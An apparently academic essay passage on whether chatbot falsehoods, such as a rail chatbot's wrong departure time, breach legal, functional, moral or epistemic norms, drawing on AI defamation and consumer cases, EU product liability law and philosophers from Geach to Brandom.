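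Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that, under Georgia law, a statement can defame someone only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts about that person. Cason considered a reasonable reader in Riehl's unusual position. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that Riehl sat on the foundation's board, knew that chatbots make things up and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. He also knew that his version of ChatGPT had an index that ended before the date of the lawsuit. Within 90 minutes he established that the allegation was false. Cason concluded that such a reader could not have taken the output as stating facts. She also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault and that he had no damages to recover, either of which was enough to defeat his claim.

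Her reasoning is closest to the reliance view because it depends on what the audience could reasonably believe. But it doesn't establish that a warning always protects the company. Unlike Riehl, a neighbour who looked Walters up and had never heard of chatbots inventing things might reasonably have believed the output.

The case also shows a limit of reliance as a ground for duty. In the rail case, the passenger who receives the false statement is also the person it harms, but Walters took no part in the conversation and relied on nothing. If the false allegation wronged him, it was because other people might have believed it. An account of what chatbots owe their users is therefore incomplete without an account of what anyone owes the people chatbots talk about.

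In LG Hamburg (2025), the Hamburg regional court considered a more ordinary reader. In August 2025, the X account of xAI's chatbot Grok sent a user a list of German organisations that supposedly depended heavily on state funding. The list included the campaigning association Campact and stated that a high share of its money came from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any. The court granted a preliminary injunction forbidding xAI to repeat the claim, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

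The judges asked how an average reader would understand the post. They saw no reason to think that users of X discount a claim because an AI wrote it. Grok described its statements as based on facts, so users would, if anything, give them special weight. The judges held that xAI was responsible for the statements because it had made them its own by presenting them on its account. Their reasoning used both the reader's reasonable understanding and something like the proxy view.

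The rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. Riehl was repeatedly warned that the output might be false, whereas readers of the Grok account were assured that it was factual. Walters also wanted damages and had to prove fault, while Campact wanted the statements to stop, which German law can require even from someone not at fault. The Hamburg order is weak evidence for a general rule because xAI submitted nothing to support Grok's claim and there was no oral hearing.

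### Google's own words

Google defended itself more vigorously in a Munich case. In January 2026, people who searched for a publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written overview above the usual results. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word. The overview began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and unrelated companies. The first source it listed was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

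Google argued that it was merely displaying other people's information and that sensible users know to check what an AI tells them. LG München I (2026), Munich's regional court, rejected both arguments on 28 May. It held that the overview was Google's own statement because it answered the question in its own words and made connections that none of the linked pages made. The court also reasoned that Google had introduced the AI and that only Google could influence its algorithms. In response to the second argument, it said that a newspaper remains liable for a false front-page headline even if readers could find the correction inside. The judges added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. The same difficulty applies to a notice under each of the rail chatbot's answers.

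The court relied on Google's control of the system and on how users would read the overview. It did not require anyone at Google to have believed or even seen the claims. Some of the sentences were opinions, which German law protects more strongly than false statements of fact, but the court gave that protection less weight here because the opinions came from an algorithm and expressed nobody's conviction. In the court's view, Google was mainly doing business and only secondarily taking part in public debate.

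The findings that the words were Google's own for purposes of liability but did not express Google's views for purposes of free speech are consistent, though they may seem unfair together. Ludwig's chess club must likewise answer for an announcement that none of its members believes. Someone who values free expression because it lets people state their convictions could reasonably give such an announcement less protection.

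The German cases also apply an unusual norm, under which whoever makes a seriously damaging factual claim has to show that it is true. Google and xAI could not do so, and the courts therefore treated their claims as untrue. The rule treats a damaging claim that is true but that nobody can support like a false one, which brings it close to Jülich's demand for certificates. The standard is lower for less damaging claims. In the Munich case, the publisher also alleged that the overview described it as working with a debt-collection firm. The court did not think this claim damaging enough to shift the burden of proof, and it refused to forbid the claim because the publisher had not shown that it was false.

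### What OpenAI said about ChatGPT

Several American states sued OpenAI in 2026, largely over the company's own statements about ChatGPT. In a complaint filed on 1 June, the Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) alleges that OpenAI's advertisements presented ChatGPT as a reliable help with tasks such as running a 2,000-acre farm and managing one's health care, and did not disclose that it can give false information. Florida's consumer law prohibits practices likely to mislead a "consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances".

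This avoids the dispute over who speaks when a chatbot answers, since nobody doubts that a company speaks in its advertisements. ChatGPT's errors serve as evidence that the advertisements were misleading. In the rail case, the equivalent would be suing over the banner that invited passengers to ask about train times instead of over the answer "23:40". One of Florida's allegations does concern the outputs themselves. Florida claims that when ChatGPT uses "I" and emotional language, OpenAI is falsely representing that the product has human characteristics.

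Florida also accuses OpenAI of breaching a duty to design a safe product. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists strict liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, among the ten counts. The state thus appeals to product design as well as to reasonable reliance. Lawyers often plead several grounds in case one fails, and they needn't say which is the most fundamental.

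Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia (Levy 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). They rely on consumer-protection law. Nebraska also invokes its Age-Appropriate Online Design Code Act, in which the legislature regulates certain design features directly (Carolino 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*). Iowa's suit comes closest to the question of false answers. It alleges false medical advice and missing warnings, and cites parents who say that ChatGPT told their teenage son a combination of drugs was safe and that he died after taking it (Opsahl 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

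OpenAI replied that it already has protections for children and wants policies that apply to the whole industry. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued in November, again alleging deceptive claims about safety. These are all still allegations, and even if the states win, a judgment based on advertising would let the company partly set the standard for its answers, because a company that promised less would be held to a lower standard.

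### Software as a product

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, replaces a 1985 law and extends product liability to software. Member states must bring their laws into line by 9 December 2026, and the new rules cover products that reach the market or enter service after that date. A claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but not that anyone was careless. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that she has shown to be likely.

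The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. The hobbyist who published a model tuned on old timetables would therefore owe the stranded traveller nothing under these rules.

Information is not a product either, and the EU's Court of Justice had already taken that position under the old law in *VI v KRONE-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Chatbots are harder to classify, because the advice is information but the software that composed it is a product. There is a good case for treating them differently from newspapers,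 since a chatbot's mistake comes from the way the product works, while a printed newspaper only carries a columnist's mistake. National courts will have to decide whether that difference is enough to make a chatbot defective when it gives bad advice.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This expectation is normative rather than predictive. To decide what people may expect, courts must consider how the maker presented the product, how people can be expected to use it, and the effect of its ability to keep learning. If the product's purpose is to prevent damage, they also consider whether it failed in that purpose. Design and function matter as evidence of what users may expect. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A maker could not simply excuse a home assistant's dangerous errors by saying that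 it was still learning, as Löhr's imagined manual for Alexa 2.0 seems to do.

But the directive protects people's safety, not their interest in the truth. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of private data, but not a missed train, an overpriced ticket or a damaged reputation. It would therefore not have compensated the rail passenger, Moffatt or Walters. Someone who took the wrong dose of a medicine on a chatbot's advice might have a claim.

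### A legal duty to tell the truth

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell want the law to go further. In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* (2024), they identify a harm they call careless speech, in which chatbots give plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. A single error may be too small to sue over, but Wachter and her colleagues fear that together such errors will degrade science, education and the truths that citizens of a democracy share.

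"Do Large Language Models Have a Legal Duty to Tell the Truth?" looks for such a duty in European human rights law and in the EU's rules on AI, online services and liability, and finds only limited duties in particular sectors. It proposes a new duty for language model providers to reduce careless speech and to bring their models closer to the truth through open, democratic processes. The paper draws on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a 2013 case in which, as LG München I explains, Germany's highest civil court held Google responsible in principle for autocomplete suggestions that its own program had generated.

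The proposal bases the duty on the role that chatbots have taken over in supplying a society with knowledge, so it resembles Nyrup's account. The duty doesn't depend on one user's reliance, so a provider could breach it through thousands of small errors even if no single user had suffered a loss.

The proposed duty is to reduce errors, not to eliminate them. It therefore avoids the objection, based on Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays, that no provider of a useful chatbot could fulfil a duty never to state falsehoods. But this makes it a duty of care with truth as its aim, and a regulator has to decide how much care is enough.

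If a regulator can penalise false answers about history or public health, the government gains influence over what counts as false. An open, democratic process does not remove this danger, because majorities can be wrong about facts. A cautious version of the duty would regulate methods, for example by requiring models to cite real sources and admit uncertainty. That would help prevent wrong train times and invented references, but it would help less with disputed questions, where the objection to government influence is strongest.

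Another objection is that people have no general legal duty to tell the truth. A lie is usually lawful unless it amounts to a specific wrong, such as fraud or defamation. Wachter and her colleagues can reply that the law already holds some professionals to higher standards, and that few individuals mislead on the scale that a faulty model can. This is a good reason to create a duty, but in giving it they accept that the duty would be new.

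### What a legal duty is evidence of

Legislatures and courts can create legal duties simply by deciding to, as Parliament did when it required people to drive on the left. A legislature might make rail companies compensate every passenger who misses a train because of a chatbot, only because the companies can spread the cost over all their fares. The passenger would get her taxi money, but that would not show that the company had told her anything.

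In part of the Munich judgment, the judges noted that if Google were liable only for obvious violations, people harmed by less obvious ones would have nobody to sue, because the linked websites had never made the statements. This is a sensible reason to make Google liable, but it is not evidence that Google was the speaker, since those people would be just as unprotected if the statements had no speaker.

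Legal terms such as "reasonably relied" and "entitled to expect" are more informative, because a judge can't apply them just by reading a statute. Rivers had to draw on a view of what airline customers may fairly take for granted, and he evidently found it obvious that they may believe the airline's chatbot. This is some evidence that he was enforcing an existing expectation rather than inventing one. But "reasonable" refers partly to what people do expect and partly to what they should be able to expect, so we can't use such rulings to choose between Graham's view that norms consist of the expectations people actually enforce and Nyrup's appeal to the norms that ought to govern a role.

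Courts have also judged machine statements without deciding whether machines have beliefs or perform speech acts. They needed to settle only what the words meant to a reader and who was responsible for them. This suggests that a practice of making and judging complaints about such statements can work while the philosophical dispute continues, though it doesn't show that the dispute has no answer.

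Courts see a biased sample of false statements, because a case usually requires a loss, a defendant worth suing and a claimant willing to sue. If a chatbot wrongly tells a passenger that the 23:10 train leaves at 23:40, but the passenger checks the departure board and catches it, there is no loss to sue over.

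## Are the resulting norms moral or merely functional?

The chatbot gave two passengers equally false answers, but one checked the departure board and caught her train, while the other was stranded. The answers may have been faulty only in the way a thermometer's reading can be, in which case the chatbot broke a functional norm and nobody needs to apologise. Or somebody may have wronged both passengers, and one of them was lucky. In that case somebody broke a moral norm, the kind whose breach can wrong a person and makes an agent blameworthy unless they have an excuse.

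### Good of its kind

Functional evaluation depends on the kind of thing one is judging. Geach explained this in *Good and Evil* (1956) by comparing a red car with a good car. If one person can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car, together they know that it is a red car. They couldn't learn that it was a good car in the same way, because a thing can only be good as a thing of some kind. "Big" works similarly, since a big flea is not a big animal.

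Geach denied that "good" is ambiguous just because different qualities make a knife good and a stomach good. "The square of" also has one meaning, although the square of 2 is 4 and the square of 3 is 9. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't know what a good one is, but can find out by learning their purpose.

Praise of this sort need not be moral. Geach points out that he can call a man a good burglar or a good cut-throat without commending him. A thing can also belong to two kinds and be a good example of only one. A tennis stroke is a human act, but a good tennis stroke isn't necessarily a good human act. Likewise, "23:40" can be a bad answer to an enquiry but an excellent way to bring customers into the station bar.

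Judith Jarvis Thomson applied a similar approach to "ought" in *Normativity*. As the philosopher Richard Holton summarised her view for MIT News, a toaster that doesn't toast is defective, and any toaster, umbrella or human being ought to do whatever keeps it from having a defect. Gideon Rosen objected with the example of a dashboard light that warns of a faulty ignition. If the ignition is faulty, the light ought to be on, but in another sense it ought to be off, because the ignition ought to be working. The rail chatbot raises the same difficulty. If the company forgot to update its timetable from 23:40 to 23:10, the chatbot ought to display 23:40, since its job is to report what the timetable contains, but in another sense it ought to display 23:10.

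Franssen argues in *The normativity of artefacts* that these judgments describe the user's reasons. Saying that a drill is malfunctioning means that its features give a person a reason not to use it for drilling, though she may still have a reason to use it for something else. A burnt-out iron makes a good paperweight, and a jammed gun may be enough for a bank robber. A malfunction also does not always give anyone a moral reason, since the quality of a man's knife has no bearing on whether he ought to kill his neighbour.

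On this account, if the rail chatbot is malfunctioning, passengers have a reason not to ask it about trains. The stranded passenger had no way of knowing it was malfunctioning. Franssen describes a man who has agreed to meet a friend at the station and doesn't know that the friend has missed the train. Given the facts, the man has no reason to go, but he is justified in going. The passenger was likewise justified in planning her evening around 23:40. So far, though, the account shows only that she had bad luck with a tool.

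### What a moral norm adds

A moral norm has an authority that doesn't depend on anyone's purposes. Howard and Laskowski (2023), in *Robust vs Formal Normativity II*, start from the difference between reasons not to move a pawn three spaces and reasons not to drive drunk. Only the drunk driver does something serious. A chess player who is bored with the rules can give up chess, but a driver can't escape the norm against drunk driving by ceasing to care about it. (Their subtitle, *No Gods, No Masters, No Authoritative Normativity*, suggests that they doubt whether any special kind of authority explains this.)

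Geach and Thomson would instead distinguish moral from functional judgments by the kind of thing judged, which is human acts for Geach and human beings for Thomson. Geach thinks moral judgments matter to everyone because nobody can avoid choosing how to act, whereas a judgment about knives guides only people who want a knife. Even if he is right, it isn't obvious that a chatbot chooses how to act, so we can't conclude from his argument which norms bind it.

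A moral norm can also protect a particular person. A chess player has no grievance over a misplaced pawn unless her opponent was cheating. A person who has been wronged can resent it and ask for an apology, and the person who wronged her may be to blame. An excuse removes the blame but may leave something to put right. If a clerk reads out the wrong time because a prankster altered her screen, she isn't to blame, but she should still correct herself as soon as she finds out.

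A functional norm, by contrast, lasts only as long as the function. If the rail company could change the chatbot's function from informing passengers to selling drinks, it could make "23:40" count as a successful answer. Passengers who complained about that answer would be unlikely to accept the change of function as a defense.

### A recommender that does its job

YouTube's recommender system shows why functional norms can't be the only ones that matter. *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (Carter 2023) describes the system as working to keep people watching, which brings in advertising revenue. It favours the video most likely to hold a viewer's attention, even when a different one better matches her interests. Researchers have linked this to the spread of conspiracy theories.

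On Simion and Kelp's account, if the recommender's function is to keep people watching and the recommender does this perfectly, it is as trustworthy as a machine can be. Carter calls this result a non-starter.

Simion and Kelp could avoid this problem by counting only representational functions, which a system performs by representing things accurately. A system that predicts from images whether bladder cancer will spread has such a function, because its value depends on its accuracy. But AlphaCode, a DeepMind system that writes computer programs, succeeds when its programs solve the problem, whether or not they describe anything. Under this restriction, neither AlphaCode nor the recommender would count as trustworthy. Carter therefore argues that the account is too generous if all functions count and too strict if only representational ones do.

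In early 2023 Carter also denied that ChatGPT had a representational function, because OpenAI had optimised it for fluent conversation even at the expense of accuracy. Developers have since trained models for correctness as well, so his description no longer fits chatbots in general, though it still fits one tuned only on how much passengers like its replies.

Rune Nyrup pressed the same objection and showed why adding a better function to the list doesn't help. Suppose engineers design one recommender to hold attention and reduce political polarisation, but it reduces polarisation only slightly. They design a second only to hold attention, and it succeeds. The second counts as more trustworthy because it fails at none of its functions, while the first fails at one, even though the first does some good. Nyrup thinks simple tools misled Simion and Kelp. A knife's function serves the person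 using it, but a recommender's function may serve a company at the user's expense.

Kelp and Simion accept that all functions count and deny that this is a problem. In their view, the recommender is trustworthy only at keeping people watching, since it has no function of preventing conspiracy theories or doing what is morally right. They compare it with a gang member whose readiness to kill on his boss's orders counts towards his trustworthiness as a gang member, however abhorrent the killing is. Moral norms apply to people, not to the recommender, and its promotion of conspiracy theories is a reason to use it with caution, change it or stop using it.

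This is a defensible account of the word "trustworthy", and it agrees with what Geach says about the good cut-throat. But on this account, a machine can satisfy every norm that comes from its functions while people have a serious moral reason to switch it off. The complaint against the recommender must therefore rest on a different kind of norm.

The reply also weakens one of Kelp and Simion's arguments. They object to theories that make trustworthiness depend on goodwill, on the grounds that people need to be able to trust diagnostic systems that outperform doctors, and a good theory should explain why that can be rational. But a gang member's trustworthiness gives only his boss, not his victim, a reason to trust him. Likewise, YouTube has a reason to trust its recommender to hold people's attention, but that gives viewers no reason to trust what it recommends. A patient can trust a tumour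 detector because its function happens to serve her.

None of this shows that the recommender itself did anything morally wrong. Carter and Nyrup show that functional norms don't cover everything people want to criticise, but moral norms might still apply only to the people who build and run the system.

### Who can be bound as a speaker?

Sparrow and Flenady argue that only a moral agent can be bound in the way speakers are. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that to assert something is to take on a commitment. The speaker must be ready to defend the claim with reasons, accept what follows from it and act accordingly. Brandom imagines a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but doesn't grasp what she has said, because she has no thought of grabbing her favourite toy and leaving. Others can hold a speaker responsible for a commitment. Since nobody can hold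 a machine morally responsible, Sparrow and Flenady conclude that machines can't assert anything.

Their own, unusual reason for thinking that machines can't be responsible is that responsibility makes sense only where remorse and punishment do, and people distinguish remorse from mere irritation by faces, voices and bodies. It is hard to say what remorse would be in something that looked like a filing cabinet. They admit that this is controversial, since many philosophers deny that a mind requires an expressive body. But they point out that their main argument works with any other reason for denying that machines are moral agents.

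Sparrow and Flenady call the result a testimony gap. They argue that a machine's output is worthless as evidence unless a person vouches for it. "Worthless" seems too strong, even by their own account. They discuss another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell. Similarly, the rail chatbot's good record gives a passenger some reason to believe its answer, even if no one vouches for it. But if Sparrow and Flenady are right, she can't treat the chatbot as having committed itself to the claim.

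Brandom says the parrot works at most as a measuring instrument. But measuring instruments can be wrong. If a painter keeps the parrot to sort tins of paint and it squawks "red" at a green one, it has failed at the job she gave it. So even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the rail chatbot has no duty as a speaker. Its answer can still break a functional norm.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, bases a related argument on respect. Suppose a man at a railway station asks a woman who looks lost whether she needs help. When she begins to explain, he says he was only curious and wishes her luck. He has treated her badly because his question invited her into a joint undertaking, which he then abandoned. A cooperative speaker has what Almotahari calls discursive respect, a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in the conversation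 and to act accordingly. People who receive this respect in a joint undertaking ought to return it, because otherwise they take advantage of their partner.

A user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes it no apology. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no discursive respect for her, because if it had, she would have owed it the same respect in return. Without that respect, a chatbot can't cooperate in conversation, so it can't assert in the way people do when they give their word.

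One might object that closing the tab wrongs nobody only because a chatbot can't be hurt. Almotahari himself suggests that people owe chatbots no discursive respect because chatbots can't be harmed by being made to feel small. If so, a chatbot might give a user's goal exactly the right weight and lack only the capacity to be hurt. Almotahari answers that nothing counts as discursive respect, or even as a close substitute, unless it obliges the other party to reciprocate. This protects the argument but makes it less clear why anyone needs discursive respect, so defined, to pass on what they know.

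Almotahari allows that chatbots may transmit knowledge the way reliable clocks do, so that a person learns from them without taking their word for it. The passenger can still demand respect from the company. If the company invites her to ask about trains and is careless about the answer, it behaves much like the man who offered the stranger help.

### Moral agents without minds

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders argued in 2004 that a moral agent needs no mind. They define an agent as a system that responds to its surroundings, can change its state without an outside stimulus, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. They distinguish being a moral agent from being morally responsible. A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something morally good, even though it is only playing a game and deserves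 no moral credit. People can likewise identify a program as the source of an evil and censure it by modifying, isolating or deleting it.

This view is attractive because it lets people say where a harm came from before they find out whether anyone was at fault, and fault may be difficult to establish when hundreds of engineers worked on a system. On this view, the rail chatbot might be the source of a small evil if it counts as an agent. It may not count as one if nothing it does in service changes how it works, although for Floridi and Sanders the answer depends on how abstractly one describes the system.

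But this would explain the passenger's complaint poorly, because it concerns the harm rather than the false answer. Suppose the 23:10 had broken down before leaving and the company had sent a replacement at 23:40. The chatbot's answer would then have caused no harm, but it would have been just as wrong about the timetable.

Carissa Véliz rejects the idea of mindless moral agents. She compares algorithms to zombies, philosophers' imaginary creatures that behave just like people but feel nothing. She argues that one must have felt pain to understand what it means to inflict it, and that something that feels nothing can't value anything or act for moral reasons. In a passage that Sparrow and Flenady quote, she writes that "algorithms are nothing but tools", and that moral agents are fully responsible for the tools they create and use.

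Véliz's claim about pain may be too strong. Some people are born unable to feel physical pain, and they can still understand why it is wrong to break someone's leg. She could reply that they experience other kinds of suffering, whereas an algorithm experiences none. The disagreement is also narrower than it looks, because Floridi and Sanders don't claim that their mindless agents are responsible for anything. Neither side gives the passenger a reason to resent the chatbot, even if repairing it is called "censure".

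A chatbot still differs from a thermometer because it can respond when someone corrects it. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, distinguishes responding to norms from owning them. To own a norm, a speaker has to recognise that it binds her, see her error as a breach, understand her reasons as a defence of what she said, and bear the consequences. A model that has accepted a correction about the capital of Australia may make the same mistake in its next conversation. Leighton concludes that the model adjusts to the norm against error without treating its earlier statement as its own commitment.

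Leighton argues that memory alone would not close this gap, because a system could retrieve its old statements without treating them as binding on what it says next. A chatbot that stood by its corrections across conversations, and withdrew later claims that conflicted with them, would therefore meet part of the requirement. Leighton would still ask whether it understood itself as the one who had made the commitment, and its behaviour may not be enough to settle that. Leighton calls the difference one of kind, which better training will not remove, but the analysis concerns only current systems.

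The rail chatbot's responsiveness to norms is useful because the company can correct the chatbot. But only something that can own a norm could owe the passenger an apology, so if Leighton is right, the chatbot did not wrong her.

### Could the norm be purely epistemic?

A third possibility is that "23:40" broke an epistemic norm, one concerned with truth, evidence or knowledge, that is neither moral nor merely functional. The answer was false whether or not it harmed anyone and whatever the company wanted the chatbot for, so the fault seems to be neither moral nor dependent on a function. This position fits the experiments in which truth predicted people's judgments about assertions better than morality did.

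It also need not involve any mysterious authority. Papineau (1999) accepts that some statements about how people ought to make judgments are true, and argues that naturalists can account for them as easily as anyone else. But these norms govern judgments, and it is doubtful that the chatbot makes any. They apply more clearly to the passenger, who formed a belief about the train. She probably complied with them, since she had good reason to trust the chatbot, so it would be odd if they bound only her.

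Falsity alone doesn't make a statement faulty, as fiction shows. So even if epistemic norms apply to statements as well as judgments, as a defender can say, something has to make truth the relevant standard for the chatbot's answer, such as its function, the company's invitation or the practice of asking at enquiry desks. Calling the norm epistemic identifies what it is concerned with, but doesn't explain why it applies or what follows from a breach.

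An epistemic norm can therefore also be functional or moral. A thermometer that reads ten degrees too high breaks an epistemic norm by failing to do its job. A doctor who reads out a test result without checking whose it is also breaks an epistemic norm, and she wrongs her patient. Sparrow and Flenady similarly say that others can criticise, exclude or even formally punish a person for a bad enough error of judgment. The epistemic position is right that the norm on "23:40" concerns truth or good grounds, but it can't settle whether anyone wronged the passenger.

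### Functional for the machine, moral for people

The remaining position assigns functional norms to the machine and moral norms to the people around it. On this view, the chatbot's answer broke a functional norm, while people have moral duties about building the chatbot, deploying it and repeating what it says. Vaesen (2006), in *How Norms In Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, defends a similar distinction between what engineers ought to do and what people say artifacts ought to do, against normative realists who hold that norms apply only to human agents.

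Franssen is closer to those opponents. He thinks that "the drill ought to work" is a category mistake if taken literally, because only people act for reasons. Someone who says it means that she is justified in expecting the drill to work. Her justification may be evidence, such as how much the drill has been tested, or a promise. When makers hand over a product, their predictions about how it will behave have the force of a promise to whoever buys and uses it, so they are morally obliged to base those predictions on good grounds.

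Functional and moral norms are connected because the functional standard specifies what the maker has promised. A malfunction can therefore be both a fault in the product and evidence that somebody broke a moral duty. This evidence is not conclusive, because careful makers sometimes produce faulty items and carelessness does not always cause a fault.

It also limits who can complain. Franssen says that a man who uses a cardboard box as a chair has only himself to blame if it collapses. Travellers who rely on timetables invented for a railway game are at first in much the same position.

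People who pass on a chatbot's answers take on duties of their own. Sparrow and Flenady hold that someone who vouches for a machine's output remains responsible for the claim. If others challenge it, "the machine said so" may excuse the person but does not justify the claim. A passenger who tells her friend about the 23:40 train has a strong excuse, because she had good reason to trust the company's enquiry service. A station announcer who reads the same answer over the loudspeaker has a weaker excuse if the correct timetable is on the desk.

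On the divided position, present chatbots have no moral duties, and there is enough for people to answer for in the meantime. An opponent might say that this excuses machines too easily, and will look outdated if some future system can take responsibility for its commitments. But the position can allow that future machines might have moral duties.

### Did anyone wrong the passenger?

On the divided position, the answer depends on how the false time reached the screen. If the company moved the train and neglected to update the timetable, it wronged the stranded passenger. It also wronged the passenger who checked the board, because it was just as careless with her answer, but it owes her little more than a correction.

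If the engineers tuned the chatbot on ratings without testing its answers against the timetable, they share the blame with the managers who put it into service. A secret order to make the chatbot give late times would be worse than carelessness.

The hardest case is a chatbot that is built and maintained with proper care and is right 999 times in a thousand. Nobody is to blame for the one wrong answer. The company still told the passenger something false through a service it had invited her to use, so it should apologise and probably pay for her taxi. But if it undertook only to provide a careful service, it kept its word, and saying it wronged her seems too strong.

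That verdict could change if the errors followed a pattern. Kelp and Simion point out that a network of people and machines can inflict injustice even if every person in it has goodwill and every machine is reliable. Nyrup gives the related example of a credit-scoring system that is accurate overall but much less so for a small minority. Suppose the rail chatbot's rare mistakes fell almost entirely on passengers who wrote to it in Polish. Each engineer might have acted in good faith, and the overall error rate would still be one in a thousand. Once the company knew about the pattern, or should have known, it would wrong those passengers by leaving the chatbot as it was.
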